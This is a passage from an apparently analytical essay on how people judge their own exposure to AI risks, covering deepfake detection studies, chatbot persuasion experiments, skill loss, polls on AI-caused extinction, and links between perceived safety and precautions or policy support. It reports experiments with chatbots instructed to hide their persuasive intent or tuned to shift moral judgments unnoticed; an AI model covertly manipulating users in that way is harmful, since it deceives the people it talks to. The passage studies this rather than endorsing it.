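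An average accuracy of 56% at spotting fakes limits how many people can be good at it. If nobody does worse than guessing, at most one person in five can be 80% accurate, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56. Most people could be good at it only if many others did much worse than guessing. Job loss is different, because most people can have a below-average risk if a few face a very high one.

Accuracy also depends on how good the fakes are. In *DF26* (2026), a study based on a new collection of deepfake videos, student volunteers labelled silent five-second clips as real or fake. They correctly labelled 52.6% of the fakes in the new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two others. Their accuracy on real videos was between 73% and 76% in all three collections.

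The students did better than the researchers suggest by describing their 52.6% detection rate as barely above chance. They called 52.6% of the fake videos fake but only 24% of the real ones, whereas people who were guessing would have called both kinds fake equally often. Half the videos each student saw were fake, so overall accuracy was about 64%, still well below the 75% and 71% they achieved with the other two collections. Most of the volunteers came from technical universities, so the general public might do worse, although longer clips with sound would give viewers more evidence to judge by.

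### How sure people are

People seem to feel as certain when judging fakes as when judging real media. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, yet their average confidence was 3.57 for real videos and 3.56 for deepfakes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports similar results among 172 people, whose confidence was 3.75 for real faces and 3.73 for synthetic faces, and 3.79 for real voices and 3.80 for synthetic voices.

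In the study of faces and voices, people who were more confident about detecting AI-generated faces also tended to be more confident about detecting AI-generated voices, with a correlation of about 0.8. But being good at one didn't make someone good at the other. Their confidence therefore probably reflected a general view of themselves more than how well they did at each task.

Equal confidence does not necessarily mean overconfidence. Someone who is 75% sure of every answer and gets 75% right has judged her ability correctly, even if most of her mistakes are about fakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* also compared people's confidence with their accuracy, and found an average mismatch of 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos, where 0 would be perfect. However, each participant apparently judged only two videos of each kind. A person who is rightly 75% sure can only score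 0%, 50% or 100% on two videos, so her confidence will differ from her score by about 0.28 on average. The mismatch was reliably larger for deepfakes, but its size is weak evidence of how overconfident people were.

*Is this real?*, a paper on how deepfakes fool both people and machines, cites two studies that found overconfidence about deepfake faces. It also describes video experiments in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, so the same level of confidence could be justified in one experiment and far too high in another.

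### Chatbots that change people's minds

A chatbot can influence people who know they are talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

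The advantage came mainly from how much information AI could supply and how quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This makes it harder to say when persuasion is harmful. Someone persuaded by ten true and relevant facts from a chatbot has become better informed, but the conversation might have felt the same to her if the facts had been false or one-sided.

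People may therefore experience being persuaded as learning. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that attitudes changed more where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.85). But how much they said they had learned did not predict whether they would act, for instance by signing a petition (−0.16). These correlations were apparently calculated across a handful of persuasion strategies rather than across individual people. If they also hold for individuals, how much someone thinks she learned from a chatbot could help her judge whether it changed her opinion, but not whether it pushed her to do something.

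*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes a stronger claim about awareness. Fifty-three participants talked to a chatbot that the researchers had tuned to shift their moral judgments, and to a control chatbot. They rated both about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers concluded that they had not been aware of the influence. The ratings give limited support for that conclusion, because a study with 53 people could miss a modest difference, and rating how convincing a chatbot is differs from reporting whether one's own views have moved. Asking participants to recall their original answers would have been a more direct test.

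Another way to test awareness is to tell people about the persuasion and see whether they reconsider. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopped for a book and could keep it or take a $1 bonus. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points when a chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 1.2 points, which could be chance, when sponsored books had merely appeared in search results.

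Some shoppers apparently hadn't realized what the chatbot was doing, or at least hadn't taken it into account. But the 5 points don't measure how many were unaware, because a shopper who had noticed the sales pitch might still give up the book out of annoyance once the researchers confirmed it, and one who hadn't might keep the book because she wanted to read it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuasive chatbot. Before the conversation, some saw only a label saying that the chatbot was AI. Others also read its actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion, which suggests that not everyone had already guessed it and allowed for it.

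These experiments suggest that people have little direct knowledge of how much a chatbot has influenced them. When they answer a survey question about it, they probably rely on a general belief about themselves, and someone who thinks of herself as independent-minded will give a low estimate. None of the experiments tested whether people expect a chatbot to influence them less than it would influence someone else, so they didn't measure third-person perception.

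### Whether other people are as gullible as they seem

Davison ended his discussion by asking whether the gap arises because people overestimate a message's effect on others or because they underestimate its effect on themselves. Deepfakes offer an unusually good chance to find out, because researchers can test how well people detect them in an afternoon, whereas a ten-year forecast about jobs takes ten years to check.

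As with the accountants' estimates of job loss, the gap alone can't show which answer is wrong. Suppose the average person catches 53 of 100 fake videos, roughly as the students did with the newest ones. People who say 73 for themselves and 53 for others then overrate themselves, while people who say 53 and 33 underrate others. A campaign to make people more cautious might help the first group, but it wouldn't help the second.

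People seem to underrate others' judgment, at least about news. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* combines research from 40 countries and finds that people can spot false news and tend to doubt true news, so they are not very gullible. Vogler and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Altay and Acerbi, who argue that people consider misinformation a threat because they assume others are gullible.

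This may be less true of deepfakes. The *DF26* students accepted 47% of the fakes as real and rejected 24% of the real videos, so they were more likely to believe a fake than to doubt a real video. Someone who thinks a good deepfake would fool many people is correct, though she may be wrong if she thinks it wouldn't fool her.

Too much doubt can also make people worse at forming true beliefs. If 10 in every 1,000 videos a person watches are fake and she judges them as the students did, she will catch about 5 of the 10 and wrongly reject about 238 of the 990 real ones. Only about 2% of the videos she rejects will be fake. Real viewers are probably less suspicious than students who know they are taking a test, so they should reject fewer real videos. But a warning that makes people more suspicious of everything could easily lead them to lose more true beliefs than it prevents false ones. Participants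 in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* said they had become more vigilant about AI-generated content, and they recognized that their precautions were fragile and burdensome.

### Losing the skill to judge

People can also become worse at judging things for themselves by letting AI do it for them, even if everything the AI tells them is true. An accountant who asks a chatbot about every unusual transaction may get good answers for years and gradually lose the ability to notice when an answer is wrong.

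Few Americans say that chatbots have hurt their creativity or made them less informed. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 11% of adults thought using chatbots hurt their creativity, 21% thought it helped and 17% saw no difference. Five percent said chatbots made them less informed. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, about 22% of users reported harm to their creativity and about 10% said they were less informed.

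People report more harm to their creativity than to how informed they are, which makes sense because harm to creativity is easier to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem knows that she didn't write it, but if it gives her the wrong date for a battle, she will think she has learned something.

Being informed is also different from being able to find things out. A student may know more history because of a chatbot but be less able to judge a historical source without one. She could truthfully tell Pew that chatbots make her better informed even if she had lost some of that skill. The question about creativity comes closer to measuring an ability, but people may answer it based on what they produce with a chatbot's help, not what they could produce alone.

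To find out whether people think they are less affected than others, a pollster would have to ask chatbot users how chatbots affect the average user's creativity. A question about whether AI will make people in general less creative in the future would not be comparable, because respondents might think of children who never learn to write without AI, and a 50-year-old who already writes well could reasonably expect less harm to herself. Non-users would also complicate the comparison, since some may avoid chatbots because they want to keep their skills.

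The accountant may not notice that she is losing skill. Suppose she used to find 80 of every 100 errors in a set of accounts and now finds 95 with AI, but after two years of using it would find only 70 without it. She is right that AI has improved her work, and she has no reason to notice the drop from 80 to 70 until the software is unavailable or makes a mistake she would once have caught. As with the fake videos, she may see the weakness more easily in someone else, such as a new colleague who is helpless without AI.

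A researcher could measure the loss of skill by testing people without AI before they start using it and again some months later, and comparing them with similar people who never used it, since skills can fade or improve for other reasons. Testing people only while they have help would not show how well they judge alone. Diel and colleagues, for example, report that various forms of help raised the accuracy of deepfake detection to 65%. The help included training with feedback, which may give people a lasting skill, and AI support, which may leave them no better than before once they lose access to it.

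## Human extinction from AI

AI could take the accountant's job but not her colleague's, or fool her uncle with a fake video that she recognizes. Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, so none of them would have had a lower risk than the others. If she is asked in a survey how her risk from extinction compares with that of an average person her age, the correct answer is therefore nearly always "the same".

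Her risk can still be lower than humanity's, because she may die of something else first.

### Dying before it happens

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 75 years, and that no year is more dangerous than another. If the accountant has 35 years left to live, extinction can only kill her during those 35 years. Her chance of dying in it is

10% × 35/75 ≈ 4.7%.

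Nobody knows how long she will live, but the calculation works just as well with an average. If she is equally likely to live another 25 years or another 45, the answer is still 4.7%. (If some years are more dangerous than others, one has to multiply each year's chance of extinction by her chance of still being alive then, and add up the results.)

| Years left to live | Chance of dying in the extinction |
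|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 2.7% |
| 35 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 6.7% |
| 75 | 10% |

A person who rates her own risk below humanity's can therefore be correct, and so can everyone in a survey at once. That was impossible when accountants estimated their own risk of losing a job and the average accountant's, because both figures described the same people. The 10% risk to humanity covers 75 years, and most of today's adults will die before that period ends. If adults with 35 years left put humanity's risk at 10% and their own at 4.7%, the 5.3-point gap is not evidence of a mistake.

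People of different ages do face different risks. A woman with 10 years left to live is less likely than the average person to die in an extinction caused by AI. Among people of the same age, those in good health face a higher risk because they can expect to live longer. If the accountant exercises and can expect 40 more years while her colleague can expect 35, her risk is 5.3% and his is 4.7%. Someone who thinks she is less likely than her peers to die of heart disease should therefore, to be consistent, think she is slightly more likely to die in an extinction.

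A person with 35 years left to live would lose less from human extinction than humanity would. If extinction came during those years, she would lose about half of them on average, whereas humanity would lose every later generation. She can therefore judge extinction to be far worse for humanity than for herself without deceiving herself.

### Catastrophes that some people survive

Comparing people's estimates of their own risk with their estimates of the average person's risk makes sense if a catastrophe would leave survivors. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills one person in ten. The average person's risk of dying in it is 20% × 10% = 2%, but an individual's risk could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on factors such as where they live. If people in a representative sample put the average person's risk at 2% but their own at 1% on average, some of them must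 be wrong, perhaps because too many expect to be among the nine in ten who survive.

Some surveys cover dangers on roughly this scale. *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey of US adults, defines a "global risk" as an event that could cause significant harm to at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents could take such a risk seriously and still expect it to harm other people rather than themselves.

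Even a question about extinction may make people think of a disaster with survivors. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* have given the public familiar ways to imagine losing control of AI. In both, some humans survive and fight back. Someone thinking of such a film may imagine herself among the survivors, and her comparative optimism would then be about a different event from the one in the question.

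### Mistakes people can still make

The accountant may underestimate the chance of extinction. If the true chance is 10% and she estimates 1%, she will put her own risk at about 0.5% when it is really 4.7%. She is too optimistic about everyone, so she shows absolute optimism, but her self-other gap is zero.

A person may also accept a 10% chance of human extinction but be wrong about when it would happen. If all the danger falls in the next 20 years, and she would otherwise live that long, her own risk is the full 10%. If it all falls more than 35 years from now, after she would have died anyway, her risk is zero. Someone who expects extinction only in her great-grandchildren's time can therefore agree with the most worried experts about the risk to humanity and still underestimate her own.

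A third possibility is that she expects to survive. Researchers could detect this with a survey today, without knowing what AI will do, because her answers would be inconsistent. Suppose she gives extinction a 10% chance within 20 years, and herself a 95% chance of living that long if it doesn't happen. Her chance of dying in the extinction must then be between 9.5% and 10%, so an answer of 2% would contradict her other two.

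A researcher would have to check what a respondent meant by extinction, because humanity could die out without anyone being killed if people stopped having children. The think tank Rethink Priorities mentions that the polling company YouGov had listed infertility among the possible causes of human extinction. A respondent who imagines AI companions replacing families could expect humanity to end and still expect to die of old age.

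Finally, she may say that extinction is likely but never worry about it, as people in Fiske's review seldom worried about nuclear war. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a 4.7% risk over 35 years is about 1 in 750 each year, and she may see no way to reduce it. If she put the risk at 50% within ten years and still never thought about it, there would be more reason to doubt that she believed it. Rethink Priorities cautions that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

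### Experts who disagree

Researchers can't show that people's probabilities are too low or their dates too late without knowing roughly what the right answers are, and experts can't tell them. *Polls and surveys*, compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists several expert surveys. In one from 2022, AI researchers gave "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" a median probability of 5% and an average of 14%. The average was higher because some of them gave very high answers.

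In another survey, AI safety researchers gave median probabilities of 20% for a catastrophe caused by too little technical research and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what their users intended. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to 99%. If these probabilities applied to extinction over the next 75 years, with the danger spread evenly, the accountant's risk would be between 0.5% and 46%.

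Even the median depends on which experts are asked. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers, while people who build AI for a living have reasons to think it is safe. PauseAI reports that people in the UK put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%. That is nearly twice the AI researchers' median and less than half of either median from the safety researchers, so it is hard to call the British public complacent or alarmist.

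Forecasts of when AI will become very capable have also changed quickly. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2022 survey in which half the experts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans before 2061. A larger 2023 survey estimated an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The questions differed slightly, but 14 years is a large change between surveys only a year apart.

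The American public expected powerful AI much sooner than the experts did. In the non-profit Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years and superintelligence in five. But the survey didn't define the terms, and 34% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, so many respondents probably had less capable systems in mind. The date such systems arrive is also weak evidence of when, or whether, they would cause extinction.

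The eventual outcome won't provide a benchmark either, because a single outcome can't show whether an estimate of 10% was right.

### What Americans said in 2023

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*) questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 for a supplement to the AIMS survey. Of those with an opinion, 47.9% agreed at least somewhat that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). In the main AIMS survey in spring 2023, 58.7% of a separate sample agreed that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", while more agreed that they may be harmful to people in the USA (70.4%) and to future generations (74.7%).

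The two statements differ too much for the 11-point difference between extinction and personal harm to be meaningful. A scam or a lost job would count as personal harm, and "may" requires only that harm be possible. The surrounding questions also differed, since the main survey focused on how people should treat AIs that can feel, while the supplement focused on safety. Both surveys randomized much of their question order, so a fixed order is unlikely to explain the difference.

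Still, the results give no sign that people expect to survive human extinction. Anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within their lifetime should agree that it may harm them, and at least as many people agreed with that as expected extinction. This doesn't prove that everyone who expected extinction also agreed that AI may harm them. The supplement put both statements to the same respondents, so its published data could show how many agreed with the statement about extinction but disagreed with the one about personal harm. Some of those respondents might expect to die before extinction happens.

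It is also doubtful that nearly half of Americans really expected extinction. In the same supplement, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI down, and 37% agreed with one opposing it. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people seem to agree with almost any statement.

When pollsters asked how likely extinction was within a stated period, far fewer people expected it. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, report a poll of 2,444 US adults that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023. Here are its results beside those of the AIMS supplement and a YouGov poll from the same month:

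| Poll in 2023 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement | Agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| YouGov | Extinction from AI is very or somewhat likely, with no period named | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely in the next 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely in the next 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
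| AIMS supplement | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount about AI in daily life | 28% |

Some people may expect extinction only after 50 years, which would explain part of the difference between 44% and 22%. The polls also used different answer options and recruitment methods. Most Americans apparently thought extinction from AI was unlikely within the lifetime of a middle-aged adult, and people who believe this can feel safe without feeling invulnerable.

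Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" is ambiguous. It can mean that people think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. A calm person who gives extinction a 1% chance could honestly choose "very concerned". For this reason, the poll also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said little or not at all.

The question about worry covered every kind of harm from AI, to respondents and to society, so it can't show how many people believed in extinction without worrying about it. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find losing a job easier to imagine than extinction, and that they think about it more because they may be able to do something about it. If so, perceived control could make people feel safer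 than others but still worry more often.

People also overestimated how much others worried about extinction. About 9% considered extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, but the median respondent guessed that 13% of Americans did. Some respondents may have hidden their fears to avoid seeming irrational. Respondents may also have guessed too high because people tend to overestimate small percentages.

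These answers date from the months after ChatGPT's release, and people may answer differently now. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% in various polls, but "concern" is just as ambiguous here. It would be more useful to ask the same people both how likely they think extinction is within their own lifetime and how often they worry about dying in it.

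### Headlines about the end of humanity

Some critics of AI companies say talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

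Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Reading about it did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the third experiment, all 4,800 participants rated how likely each kind of harm was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. They thought existential harm was much less likely than immediate harm but would have about the same impact.

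It would have been strange if participants had thought extinction as likely as biased decisions and misinformation, since AI systems already produce those harms and human extinction would be unprecedented. A participant who expected extinction in 2050 could also have given a low rating, because the question covered only ten years. The low ratings therefore suggest disbelief in extinction or a belief that it was more than ten years away, but the ratings can't show which mattered more.

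The similar ratings for impact are more surprising, because a disaster that killed everyone would surely matter more than biased software. This may be because the answer scale ran only from 1 to 10. Someone who rated misinformation an 8 could rate extinction only two points higher, even if she thought it was a million times worse. People may also have found extinction too abstract to rate. They might have rated it higher if they had thought only about themselves, since it would kill them.

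Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate what AI might do to the world, and none of the questions they list was about the participants' own risk. But a caption in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". Someone could think job losses far more likely than extinction, as nearly everyone should, and still be more afraid of extinction.

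### The message that came last

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. They found messages about jobs the most compelling, followed by messages about children, and ranked messages about existential risk last.

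This method measures how compelling each message is relative to the others, not how compelling it is by itself. A respondent has to call some messages the most compelling and others the least, even if she finds all 18 alarming or all 18 boring. The result therefore shows that existential risk moved people less than the other themes did, but they may still have found it compelling.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a single message can strongly affect a theme's average. In the mental health theme, one line about AI as a therapist lowered the average considerably.

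Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation is closest to the idea that people reassure themselves. The message test didn't measure any of the three, and some of its results don't fit them well.

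Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although both are presumably about dying. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. If they had been defending themselves against thoughts of death, one might have expected them to dismiss the idea.

Personal experience doesn't explain the ranking very well either. People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though many of them must have retired. People without children also ranked messages about children second. These respondents seem to have cared about what would happen to others (sociotropic concern). They may have found a struggling grandchild easier to picture than human extinction.

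People aged 18 to 24 were a partial exception, with existential risk coming fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that it did worst in every demographic group. These respondents have the most years left, so by the arithmetic above they have the highest chance of dying in an extinction. A simpler explanation might be that younger people think extinction is more likely than older people do, as they did in the Rethink Priorities poll.

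A low ranking can also reflect what people think needs attention first. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 59% of the American public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing, which 36% mentioned, was that other problems were more important, particularly climate change.

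If those people were typical of everyone who disagreed, about 9% of the public rejected the statement at least partly for this reason (0.26 × 0.36 ≈ 0.09). Someone who prioritizes climate change may think extinction from AI is unlikely or far off, or may think it quite possible but still want governments to deal with the climate first.

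## Whether feeling safe changes what people do and support

An accountant who thinks AI threatens her job can take a course, and if she worries about fake videos, she can check where they came from. These private precautions mainly protect her. She can also support public measures, such as retraining schemes or rules on deepfakes, which protect many people. She can take almost no private precautions against human extinction, so she would have to rely almost entirely on public measures.

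An accountant who feels safe from losing her job to AI has a reason to skip precautions, but not necessarily to oppose government measures. Suppose losing her job would cost her $30,000 and a $2,000 course would halve her risk of losing it. The course pays for itself only if her risk is above about 13% (0.13 × ½ × 30,000 ≈ 2,000). If her risk is really 20% but she thinks it is 10%, she will skip a course worth taking. She may still think that 30% of accountants will lose their jobs and want the government to pay for their retraining.

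Her decision about the course depends on her own risk, not on how it compares with anyone else's. If she puts her own chance of losing her job at 20% and her colleagues' at 40%, she thinks she is safer than they are but still has good reason to enrol. A self-other gap therefore does little to predict whether someone will take precautions, unless her estimate for herself is also low.

### Precautions against illness

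Most of the research on precautions is about health. Dolinski and colleagues mention that smokers who underestimated their chance of getting cancer were less likely to quit than smokers who judged it accurately. Unrealistically optimistic women were less likely to have a mammogram. College students who were unrealistically optimistic about alcohol problems had more of them 6, 12 and 18 months later. Optimism can also make people do too much, since patients who overestimate a treatment's benefits and underestimate its side effects may accept treatment they don't need.

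These correlations are hard to interpret because people who take precautions have good reason to feel safer. Imagine 100 accountants who are about to hear of the $2,000 course. Half of them put their own risk at 20%, and 40 of those 50 enrol. The other half put theirs at 10%, and only 10 of them enrol. Everyone who takes the course then correctly halves her estimate. A researcher who surveys all 100 afterwards will find this:

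| Estimate of own risk | Accountants | Took the course |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |

The accountants who feel safer are more likely to have taken the course. The researcher might conclude that feeling safe makes people careful, although worry made them enrol. The older WeChat users in China may be a real example. Those with better fact-checking habits felt further ahead of other people, perhaps because they did check.

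One solution is to ask people about their risk first and observe their behaviour later. Another is to ask how likely the harm would be if they took no precautions, so that the precautions can't affect the answer.

The study of students and alcohol followed people over time, but that doesn't isolate the effect of optimism. Unrealistically optimistic students are, by definition, at more risk than they think, so they should have more drinking problems later than students who correctly consider themselves safe, even if optimism has no effect on how much anyone drinks. The fair comparison is with students who drink just as much but know the risk.

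### Vaccines and people who saw no difference

In *Do unbiased people act more rationally?*, Izydorczak, Dolinski and colleagues (2023) found that people who felt safer than others were not the least willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19, which suggests that feeling safer did not make them careless. They combined six of their own surveys from the summer of 2020, before a vaccine was available. The 2,409 German, Italian, Polish and American participants rated their own risk of infection and other people's, and then how likely they were to take a vaccine, from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 11 (quite certain).

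| Own risk compared with others' | Share of participants | Average willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ("optimists") | 52% | 6.98 |
| The same ("realists") | 33% | 6.36 |
| Higher ("pessimists") | 15% | 7.38 |

The realists were the least willing. The difference between optimists and pessimists could have been due to chance. All the differences were small compared with the variation within each group, which was typically about 3 points.

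"Realist" is misleading here because it means only that a person rated herself and others the same overall. Someone who thinks everyone is certain to catch the virus counts as a realist, and so does someone who thinks nobody will. The result therefore doesn't show that people who judge their risk accurately are less willing to get vaccinated.

The researchers checked whether realists saw less danger overall, which they did not, and whether they finished the survey faster, as they might have if they had been clicking the same number throughout. They did not do that either. In two later studies, Izydorczak and colleagues again found that realists were less willing to get vaccinated, and found no sign that a different sense of control explained it. Realists did hold more moderate views on whether the vaccine or the disease was the greater threat. Perhaps people with no strong opinion about COVID-19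 tend to rate everyone's risk the same and are also in no hurry to get vaccinated.

These surveys measured whether people intended to take a vaccine that did not yet exist, and some of the optimists may have felt safe because they planned to take it. Still, the surveys give no reason to expect that optimists will take more precautions if they come to see their risk as equal to everyone else's.

### Telling German workers what machines can do

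The best evidence on precautions against AI and other automation comes from the experiment in which Lergetporer and colleagues told a random half of 3,012 German workers what share of their occupation's core tasks machines could already do. Because the split was random, any later difference between the two groups should be an effect of the information.

Workers in highly automatable occupations, who had underestimated automation the most, also changed their minds the most. On average, those who had not received the figure thought machines could do 30% of the tasks in their own job. Among those who had, the average was about 13 points higher. The researchers then asked everyone how likely they were, within two years, to take a course of at least 120 hours to improve their skills, or to retrain for a different occupation:

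| | Highly automatable occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of further training, without the information | 37.6% | 44.1% |
| Effect of the information | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Chance of retraining, without the information | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| Effect of the information | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |

Neither effect in the right-hand column was distinguishable from zero. The information therefore increased willingness to train among the workers with the most reason to do so, and nearly closed the gap between them and everyone else. It also raised the share of wages these workers would give up during a long course by 2.6 percentage points. Workers over 60 hardly reacted, which makes sense because they had few years left to benefit.

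Workers who say they will probably train may not do so, and the researchers did not follow them to see who enrolled. At the end of the survey, they offered everyone more information about courses and funding. Only 38.6% accepted, and those who had learned their occupation's figure were no more likely to accept than the rest. Many workers also faced obstacles unrelated to feeling safe: 45% mentioned money, 45% a lack of support from their employer and 35% a lack of time.

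The information changed what workers planned to do but not what they wanted from the government. Among workers who did not receive it, 62.5% favoured compulsory training for people whose occupations are affected by structural change and digitalization, and the share was about the same among those who did. This fits the idea that people's private precautions depend on their own risk, while their support for public measures depends on something else. But compulsory training is an unusual test of this idea, because workers who had just learned that their own occupation is highly automatable would have to attend the training themselves.

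### Support for public measures

Political scientists have often assumed that people support unemployment benefits for much the same reason they buy insurance. On that view, a worker who feels safe from AI should care less about them. If concern for society as a whole (sociotropic concern) matters more than her own risk, she may want generous benefits because she expects others to need them.

Even if she feels certain of keeping her own job, she might also have selfish reasons to support policies that help people who lose theirs. Mass unemployment could raise crime in her city or leave her clients unable to pay her.

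Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's University of St. Gallen working paper *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) tested how using AI affects these attitudes. In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. All participants had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the others not to.

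Using ChatGPT did not make people think they were more likely to lose their job to technology within five years. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, both for people like themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they favored government help with training more, and placed themselves further left politically. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also seemed to rise, but those results were borderline.

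Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected AI to bring gains for themselves and disruption for others, and wanted the government to help those who lost out. This is plausible, but they proposed it as an alternative to their preregistered predictions that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. None of the rating questions asked about other people's jobs. Answers to the questions closest to concern for society, about whether AI threatens humanity and whether it does more good than harm, moved in the reassuring direction.

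Self-interest could also explain the strongest result. A person who has just found ChatGPT useful may want the government to provide training because she would like to take a course herself.

The differences between men and women raise another doubt about the sociotropic explanation. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men who used ChatGPT, but fell by about the same amount among women. The share who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills was higher among men who used ChatGPT than among men who didn't (10% against 8%), but lower among women who used it (7% against 13%). Both sexes therefore supported benefits more when more of them feared losing their job, as the older theory predicts. These shifts are uncertain, though, because so few people in either group were worried.

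People may also feel differently once more workers have lost their jobs to AI. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that its experiment took place when tools like ChatGPT were new, and that people may feel more at risk personally as companies adopt them. The researchers plan to study whether self-interest then matters more.

Research on occupations in Western Europe points the other way. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution and left-wing parties less, and the mainstream right more. The paper attributes this to workers expecting AI to raise their wages, which gives them less reason to want redistribution. The two results could both be true, because doing three short tasks with ChatGPT is very different from spending a career in an exposed occupation.

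### When workers watch AI do their own job

In an unpublished paper, *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig made the threat to people's own work much more concrete by showing workers videos of a large language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the videos affected workers' support for restricting the technology, for instance through an automation tax or AI regulation, but not their support for traditional redistribution. The videos presumably increased support for restrictions.

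An accountant who watches AI reconcile a set of accounts could well respond this way, because a tax on automation might save her job, while redistribution would only make losing it less painful. Haslberger and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment that Gallego ran with other colleagues. People who received information about technological risks became more supportive of slowing technological change, but not of compensating those it harmed.

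In the UK experiment, by contrast, people who used ChatGPT became less supportive of limiting AI. They had used it as an assistant, whereas Anelli's participants watched AI do a central part of their work without them. The way people encounter AI may therefore affect their support for limits as much as exposure itself does.

Someone who sees AI do her own job also learns what it might do to other people's, and may want regulation for their sake. So the videos did not necessarily work by making workers feel less safe. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show some accountants a video about accounting and others a video about an equally skilled occupation, then compare the groups' worries about themselves and about others.

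Written information seems to have less effect. According to UC Merced, in a study of 2,440 US adults, Menon and Zhang had some participants read about the rapid development of generative AI. Those participants expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences were essentially unchanged.

### From wanting action to signing a petition

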